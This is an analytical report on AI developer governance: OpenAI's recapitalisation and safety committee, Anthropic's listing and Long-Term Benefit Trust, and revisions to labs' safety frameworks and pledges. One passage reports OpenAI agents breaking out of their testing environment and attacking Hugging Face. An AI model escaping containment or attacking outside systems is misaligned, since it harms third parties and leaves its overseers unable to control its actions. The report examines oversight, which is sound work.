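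### The October 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of its business. The nonprofit would have become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After a year of talks, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

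| | 2015 nonprofit | 2019 capped-profit company | 2025 benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | Mission only | Mission before profit | Mission only on safety and security, otherwise a balance |
| Investors' returns | No investors | Capped | Unlimited |
| Who appoints directors | Nonprofit's board | Nonprofit's board | Nonprofit's board |
| Control of artificial general intelligence | Nonprofit | Nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit |

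When the deal closed, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Later fundraising has probably reduced these shares.

The Foundation's control comes from special Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to dismiss them at any time. Other stockholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the other stockholders would need 90% of the remaining shares, and the Foundation would still choose the replacement. If new share issues cut its stake to 15%, the others would need 78% of the remaining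 shares.

A more serious weakness is that the two boards have almost the same members. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board arguably tried to, but its successors owe their seats to its failure. Not For Private Gain adds that if the directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers chiefly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

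### What OpenAI's directors may consider

The attorneys general set one condition that goes well beyond ordinary benefit-corporation law. On "safety and security issues", directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the company's certificate of incorporation to include this rule. OpenAI's directors therefore could not lawfully reject the $5 billion safeguard on the ground that it cost too much, although an ordinary benefit corporation could.

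The rule forbids directors from considering the share price, but they could still sincerely make the familiar argument that a costly delay would fail the mission by letting a less careful rival develop advanced AI first.

OpenAI has also not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Releasing a model that could help a terrorist would surely count. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a decision to train a larger model, sign a military contract or spend less on monitoring. Not For Private Gain calls it unfortunate that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's interests and the mission could easily conflict.

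The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee enforces the rule. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend all the company's board meetings. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who is not on the company's board.

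California added several ways to check on OpenAI. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, whereas Delaware normally requires benefit corporations to report only to stockholders, and only every two years. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or the loss of its power over directors.

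OpenAI also kept its Charter, which promises that if a careful project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. Few commitments by any developer would require a greater sacrifice. But OpenAI did not put the promise in its certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain argues that it does not legally bind the company.

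The Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI's growth. Its stake was worth $130 billion when the deal closed and close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a 1% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $2 billion. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, presented this interest as a good thing, since a more successful company leaves more for philanthropy. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed. A delay of a few months should hardly affect a 15-year target, though it might if OpenAI lost its lead as a result.

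### Has the safety committee used its power?

Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging, though the public does not know which models these were or how long they were delayed. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee's authority, or that the committee has only asked for delays that cost the company little.

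OpenAI faced a harder test of whether it would put safety first when its agents broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, which the company disclosed in July. On 27 June its staff had linked suspicious activity to the agents' testing but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed testing. Around 700 agents eventually took part in the attack.

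Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warnings. If it didn't, its power to halt releases didn't help, because the harm came from models that OpenAI had not yet released. The committee may oversee development as well, but its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Part-time directors can hardly follow what thousands of agents do over a weekend, though they can read a safety report before a launch.

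In September, ten months after the recapitalisation, OpenAI had not yet named the second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. It had added two people to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose companies OpenAI features as customers on its website. Not For Private Gain is not neutral, since it opposed the restructuring and OpenAI subpoenaed one of its authors, Nathan Calvin. Even so, it credits the company with several improvements, and OpenAI could answer most of its complaints by publishing a few documents.

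### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued the company for $150 billion over its shift away from its original nonprofit form. A jury rejected the suit on 18 May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*; Gioino). The verdict removed the largest private legal threat to the new structure, but it doesn't establish that the Foundation is protecting the mission. The two attorneys general are responsible for policing that, and they are better placed to do so than Musk, who owns a competitor.

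Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI confidentially filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing, as ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported. Altman was reportedly willing to wait until 2027 to get a valuation of $1 trillion. The Next Web's *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to hold out for $1tn* adds that shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell by as much as 13% on news of the possible delay.

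In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026). *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that an earlier date depended on continued growth. OpenAI was still private in early December. Its latest fundraising has already taken it past Altman's reported target, so stalled revenue is now a likelier reason to wait than the price.

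A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because only the Foundation's board can give up the Class N shares. But it would give OpenAI a public share price that could fall within minutes of a safety delay, and employees who could sell their shares would watch the price closely. Fried expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure makes it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. California's memorandum can end only with both sides' written consent, so OpenAI would have to persuade the state's elected attorney general, and if refused, it could ask the next one.

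## Can Anthropic's trust hold the company to its mission now that its shares are traded?

Anthropic has gone public, a step OpenAI keeps postponing. It sent regulators a confidential draft of its plans on 1 June, filed publicly on 26 October and began trading on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). Its main protection against the pressure this brings is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and elect a majority of the board. On the first day of trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when the mission and the business conflict. Outside investors certainly can't, but it is much less certain whether the trust could say no to the founders, because the listing gave the founders votes they had never had before.

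### Who holds which votes

In an ordinary company, each share carries a vote and a claim on profits. In its registration statement, Anthropic separated the two by creating five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
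| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final prospectus, explains that the trust elects four of the board's seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders' share has a majority of the general vote, so the founders and the trust choose the whole board between them. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

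Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to cast the Class F vote; otherwise, it follows the way the Class A votes split. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company, so five would have to leave. The trust's share has no expiry date. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the extra votes as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

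Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth some $20 billion at the offer price. Together they own roughly a tenth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They would then own about 2% of Anthropic but still control half the general vote. They would also lose less money from a delay, which should make caution easier. But shareholders could not vote them out if they chose to race instead.

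### What the sale raised

Anthropic (2026) priced the offering at $83 a share for 980 million shares, about 24 million of which came from existing stockholders. The price was above the expected range, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The company set aside up to a fifth of the shares for individual investors, Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running it had used their option to buy another 147 million shares. This raised the total for the public sale from the $81.3 billion first reported to $93.5 billion.

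Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought a further $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale. Zinner found that five of the seven already supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity. After fees and payments to the selling stockholders, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion, although $12.5 billion of this replaces financing that Google and AMD had promised.

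The proceeds alone exceed the $70.7 billion that Anthropic must pay under its contracts in the twelve months after September, so the company can't plausibly claim that delaying a model would soon bankrupt it.

### Who could stop a risky release?

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Its executives think the safeguards are good enough, and the trustees disagree.

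The trustees cannot order the executives to wait. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the registration statement explicitly denies the trust authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees do receive reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before its release, so they would probably hear of the problem, but the company's own staff write those reports.

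The four trust-elected directors can stop the release if they all agree, because they can outvote the other three, order a delay and dismiss a chief executive who ignores it. If one of the four sides with the founders, the release goes ahead. The trust could replace that director, but finding a new one takes weeks or months, and the company could release the model in an afternoon.

The trust has also been slow to use its power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the four board seats the trust fills was still empty in early October, after Jay Kreps resigned from it in May. That left three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three elected by stockholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive,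 broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months he could have won an evenly split vote on whether to release a model, even though the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board.

According to a chart in Zinner's analysis, one of the trust's four choices needs an additional approval. If the founders control that approval, directly or through the directors they elect, the trust can fill only three of the seven seats by itself, and a dispute over the fourth would leave the board evenly split again. If someone independent of the founders controls the approval, the requirement matters much less.

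OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions is stronger on paper, because Anthropic's directors have only the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's board and could lawfully decide that a delay would cost too much. But Anthropic's guardians are arguably more independent. The trust is separate from the company's board and its share pays it nothing, whereas the OpenAI Foundation shares most of its directors with the company and profits from its growth.

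The structure works best if the founders want to be careful and investors want them to hurry. Investors could sue over a delay but would probably lose, and they have no other way to force a release. If the founders want to hurry, holding the company to its mission depends entirely on the four directors.

### Who could overrule or abolish the trust?

If stockholders can abolish Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, its trustees have to consider how far they can go against stockholders' wishes. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked developers' safety practices, raised this objection in 2024 in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. It said that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

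When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, though it expected the trustees to agree to most changes. The required majority would rise as the trust gained the power to elect more directors. Anthropic said it included this override because the trust was an experiment, and its designers might have made mistakes that the trustees would refuse to correct.

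Some of the objection has since weakened. One worry was that large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement in court and might use this power to control the trustees. In a follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the critic reported being told, but had not verified, that such enforcement rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules. Later, loops found nothing in the charter that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes.

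That left the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published when loops wrote. The agreement is especially important because, under Delaware law, stockholders generally cannot amend a company's charter unless the board proposes the change first, and the trust elects most of the board. Anyone who wants to get rid of the trust without its consent therefore needs a way that doesn't require amending the charter.

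Press reports before the filing said that abolishing the trust would take 85% of voting power. If that meant 85% of today's general vote, the founders, with 50.1%, would need another 34.9 points from Class A, or about 70% of all Class A votes. Public investors could then protect the trust by withholding their votes, or help the founders abolish it.

Mowshowitz concluded instead that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. His reading is probably more reliable, because he based it on the whole filing and it would explain why Anthropic created Class E stock, which gives employees nothing but votes on a few matters. It also fits Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally can't affect a vote's outcome.

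If he is right, neither the founders nor the employees can remove the trust alone. How well this protects the trust depends on how many employees would have to agree to remove it, and on what they would want in a crisis. The only close precedent is discouraging, because more than nine in ten of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board in November 2023. That share would have cleared even an 85% threshold.

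Anthropic's employees may be more cautious than OpenAI's were, and many joined because of its stated mission. Founders who wanted to release a dangerous model would have to explain to thousands of them why the trust was wrong, and the argument would probably leak within hours. But the employees also own shares, which they can now sell publicly. If the trust blocked a model while a competitor released a better one, employees deciding whether to support the trust would be weighing their own savings as well as safety.

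The trust may therefore do best to act early, before a model is finished and much money depends on it. A quiet request for another month of testing would give people far less reason to organise a vote than a six-month delay of the company's main product.

### The case for letting someone overrule it

A Harvard Law School paper on "mission guardians" compares the bodies that OpenAI, Ben & Jerry's and Anthropic set up to protect a purpose other than profit, and defends giving investors an override. Gioino's June report on the paper ran under a headline about a safety mission that "Wall Street can veto".

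Ben & Jerry's is a useful comparison because the board protecting its mission had written powers and still lost. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to leave the brand's social mission to an independent board. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. But Unilever owned the assets, and the following year it sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, which kept selling there. The board sued but failed to reverse the sale.

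OpenAI's board had full legal power to dismiss Altman but had to reinstate him under pressure from people with no formal power over it. One argument for allowing an override of Anthropic's trust is that investors and staff will find some way to resist any overseer they can't tolerate. A published procedure with a high threshold may do less damage than threats like those OpenAI's board faced, and a trust that loses one vote may still be able to object later.

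The trust also raises a problem of accountability. According to Zinner, Anthropic's existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of the board. They serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. This keeps investors from choosing trustees, but it also means that nobody outside the trust could ordinarily replace trustees who became careless or came to share an eccentric idea of the public good.

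These are good reasons for having some override, but not for giving it to investors. A safety delay matters most when it is expensive, which is when investors have the strongest reason to reverse it, and the people a catastrophe would harm have no vote. An override that also needed the consent of an outside public body would correct bad trustees without giving the decision to those who profit from ignoring them. OpenAI, for example, needs California's consent to end its agreement with the state.

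On Mowshowitz's reading, the headline about Wall Street is also out of date, because Anthropic has moved the power to overrule the trust from its investors to its founders and staff. This is an improvement if founders and staff care more about the mission than shareholders do, which is probably true today. But it makes the trust a weaker check on the founders, because their support is now half of what anyone needs to overrule it.

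### Are the trustees the right people?

Mowshowitz also objects that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic says the trust should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four current trustees Lichtenberg lists made a career in AI safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who also advises the government on national security.

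Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI systems behave as intended, was one of the trust's first trustees. He left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at a US government institute, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Another trustee, Jason Matheny, had left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with the policy work of the RAND Corporation, the research organisation he ran.

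The directors chosen by Anthropic's trustees lack technical skill. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell was finance chief at Microsoft and General Motors. They know how to run very large companies, and Narasimhan's industry has long experience of proving products safe before selling them. But if Anthropic's researchers wrongly told the board that a model was safe, it is hard to see who among the trustees or their directors would notice. This weakens one possible defense of the trust, that the trustees' main job is to choose directors, which takes good judgment about people more than technical skill. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on this structure. The fifth trustee's seat was still empty when Anthropic issued the final prospectus, so the trustees could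 fill the gap in expertise without changing any rule.

There is little evidence that the trust influences decisions. It has elected directors, and Anthropic consults it on changes to the company's safety policy, but there is no publicly known case of the trustees or their directors delaying a model or overruling the executives. The trust may be passive, executives may drop plans they expect it to oppose, or it may have objected in private and won. OpenAI's safety committee asked for two delays, and the public learned of them only because the committee's chair testified in a lawsuit. Anthropic could resolve much of the doubt by reporting each year how many times the trust or its directors asked for a change and what happened next.

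The listing makes resignation a more effective form of protest. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how a public company is run, the company must disclose it within four business days. A trust-elected director who thought a model too dangerous could therefore alert investors by resigning. That threat might influence an executive more than a lost vote would.

### What investors have been told

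Buyers of the stock had some warning that safety might cost them money. Mowshowitz takes the registration statement to mean that the company does not fully maximise profits. But he thinks Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety".

It is odd for Anthropic's prospectus to play down the possibility that the company will put its mission ahead of profit. Shareholders who bought after a clear warning can hardly complain when it comes true, so this was the easiest opportunity Anthropic will ever have to say that it might withhold a profitable model for a year. Anthropic told them that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. A director who proposed slowing down alone would now have to argue against what the company told investors it must do to survive.

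Anthropic may be sincere about this stance, and its warning about falling behind is probably true. But investors bought the shares on that understanding, and the share price now reflects their expectations. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Investors who accept losses for faster growth may be much less patient with a decision to grow more slowly.

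They can express this without votes. Anthropic's commitments come to several times its cash, and Mowshowitz expects it to need still more computing. It will have to pay for that from revenue, new borrowing or new shares, and a low share price makes issuing shares expensive. A low price also makes it harder to keep researchers who are paid partly in stock.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Their shares are almost entirely non-voting, but they have influence as suppliers because Anthropic runs its models on their machines. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence a decision about safety. If one did, the trust could object only through the directors it elects, who would have to weigh the model's danger against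 the risk of losing the computers that run it.

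## Do developers keep their safety promises when keeping them is costly?

A developer's safety framework sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. These rules ought to stop a dangerous model long before a director or trustee has to. State laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but each company largely decides what goes into it and can change it later.

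### From threshold to safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a fairly typical example. One of its thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. The usual sign was a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. If the model was notably more capable, it went through fuller tests. If staff then couldn't show that it fell well short of the threshold, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it.

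A model that passed needed stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. Anthropic had to show that the safeguards would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and that criminals and terrorists were very unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It expected the security work alone to occupy 5% to 10% of its employees. Anthropic promised to withdraw the model if it had neither the full safeguards nor equally good temporary ones. It also promised to pause training on any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

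The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards were adequate. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but neither body had to agree. The two officials could therefore proceed without a formal waiver by judging that the company had met the standard. The board had to approve any change to the policy, after consulting the trust.

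OpenAI works in a similar way. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision, although the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt a release.

A developer breaks a promise when it does something its current rules forbid, and revises a promise when it changes the rules and announces the change before acting. Revising is more honest, but it may protect the public no better if the company rewrites its rules whenever following them would be expensive.

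Anthropic has both missed and loosened its safety commitments on a small scale. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal, which is plausible, and doubled the interval to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. That May, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it narrowed the list of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic published and explained each change, but all three made the policy easier to follow.

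### Anthropic's promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), under which it no longer has to pause whenever its own safeguards fall short. It has since made four smaller revisions, most recently *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must delay | It cannot provide the required safeguards | It has a clear lead and no strong safety case, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched |
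| If a close rival is careless | It may lower its safeguards, but must admit the danger and press for regulation | It has no duty to delay |
| Who approves going ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the trust if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks |
| Outside review | Whether it followed its procedures | Also its reports on risk, in some cases or if the trust asks |

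Anthropic's new duties to delay apply only to models that could dramatically speed up research, and they do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In economic models of the race, this is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Even when Anthropic has a clear lead, its duty is temporary, because it may go ahead once it no longer believes the lead is significant. In all other cases, it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

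When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also said that its test results were rarely clear. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies were inconclusive and finished only after better models had come out. Anthropic added that the federal government had done little about safety, and that the next levels of the policy might require security against the best state hackers, which RAND had described as "currently not possible".

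These are serious reasons, but not all of them were new. Anthropic acknowledges that when it wrote the original policy in 2023, it expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped that governments would be ready to help by then. The old policy already dealt with careless rivals in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. By Anthropic's own account, that had not yet happened when it gave up its general promise.

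The timing also gives reason for suspicion. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not yet fully do the job of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that the model was safe, but probably not to pause. The next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, required at least security against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic doubted that it could meet requirements like this on its own, so the old promise might have become very hard to keep within a model generation or two.

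GovAI's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* confirms that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it would "no longer abide by" that commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objected that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but he thought breaking them officially showed more integrity than breaking them silently later. Other critics had never expected Anthropic to pause.

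Anthropic revised this promise openly, but a revision still lets down people who relied on the old text, and Anthropic encourages people to rely on its promises and practices. Amodei writes that many employees joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He calls this a "race to the top", in which good practice at one developer pushes others to match it. This works less well if recruits learn that a practice may disappear once it becomes burdensome.

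Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In February 2026, the trigger for its strictest category was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Since July, steady or slowing overall progress does not count as a dramatic acceleration, even if progress would be much slower without AI's help. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost would still cross the threshold. The company argues that a steady pace does not indicate a runaway process. That may be right, but under the new wording AI could do a great deal of Anthropic's research before the strictest rules apply.

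Some of the revisions are improvements. Since April 2026 the trust can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. If executives want to justify a dangerous model by pointing to more dangerous ones elsewhere, the board and the trust must both agree. These changes would have been useful additions to the old promise, but they are a poor substitute for it.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

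OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, let the company release only models it rated medium risk or lower after safeguards, and continue developing only those rated high or lower. At the time, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, credited both OpenAI and Anthropic with "real and costly commitments".

In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote the framework. Under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

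Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and noted that OpenAI had made its tests for political disinformation voluntary. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it says too little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI had also not yet worked out how it would respond to the most dangerous capabilities.

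The four conditions are better than nothing, particularly the public announcement, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the other three. The condition about overall risk is also weaker than it looks. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that the point it adds is small compared with the other four, but if all five relax their safeguards for that reason, the total risk rises.

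Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 as an exploratory document and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. Under the February 2025 version, whether Google follows its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Google reasoned that some safeguards do society little good unless everyone uses them. This is a fair point about securing a model's weights when a competitor gives equally capable weights away. It is less true of keeping one's own AI under control, because an AI that escaped from Google would be a new danger even if a rival's AI had already escaped.

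A critic can fairly read both clauses as permission to follow the least careful developer. The companies can reply that a public exception is more honest than a promise they would abandon under pressure. Both sides are probably right, so one reckless company could lead several others to loosen their rules.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups.

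Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. But OpenAI did not publish a revised pledge or figures showing that it was keeping the old one.

Unless OpenAI publishes its figures, it is reasonable to conclude that it broke its computing pledge, at least while the team existed. Anthropic at least told the public that its rule had changed. OpenAI's defenders could say that the pledge's four years run until July 2027 and that other teams now do the work. The pledge has also become much easier to keep, because it covered only the computing that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's capacity has tripled every year since, an assumption made only for illustration,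 a fifth of the 2023 amount is now less than 1% of the total.

### What the scorecards measure

Individual cases can mislead, because critics naturally pick the worst ones. Several groups have instead scored many companies against the same list.

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, most of the companies doing so in 2023. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for these commitments and used it to score each company on what it had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

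At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies joined later, and by late 2025 twelve had published a framework. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded those twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so every company could have scored higher without any new ideas. Nearly all the frameworks failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would stop development, which was close to what the companies had promised in Seoul.

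Some companies also missed simpler commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until some weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

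The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers a wider range of conduct. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D in existential safety, which includes whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI smarter than people. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it may grade harshly, but it also has a tie to Anthropic, the company with the best score, through Tallinn's early investment.

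All these scores rest mainly on what companies choose to publish. A developer that has excellent security but doesn't disclose it gets a zero, while one with a good policy team can score well without changing how it trains models. The scores also count promises that are easy to keep alongside ones that are hard to keep. OpenAI led the White House ranking a year after dissolving its superalignment team, because the eight commitments did not include the computing pledge. None of these results reflect Anthropic's February 2026 revision. The low grades for existential safety are more persuasive than the rest, since a company with a good plan for controlling superintelligence would have strong reason to publish at least an outline.

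California's penalties for misleading the public should make some of these promises more reliable. But OpenAI has written a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. The state may therefore find these narrower documents easier to enforce than the promises that would cost developers the most to keep.

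### When a company did hold back

Amodei writes that Anthropic has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. In 2022, for example, Anthropic had a working version of Claude months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. That decision probably cost it a great deal, since ChatGPT became the product most people associate with AI. But Anthropic was then a small research company with hardly any customers, and it had not yet committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

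Anthropic's use of ASL-3 in 2025 is better evidence that a written rule can work. Anthropic was not sure that its new model had passed the threshold for biological weapons, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, as its policy required. It says that it built better filters against dangerous requests because of the policy, and that it managed all this "at reasonable costs". But it later withdrew its promise to meet the next level before finding out what that would cost.

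When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their systems before attackers had a similar model. The restriction kept Anthropic from selling Mythos to many other customers who would have bought it.

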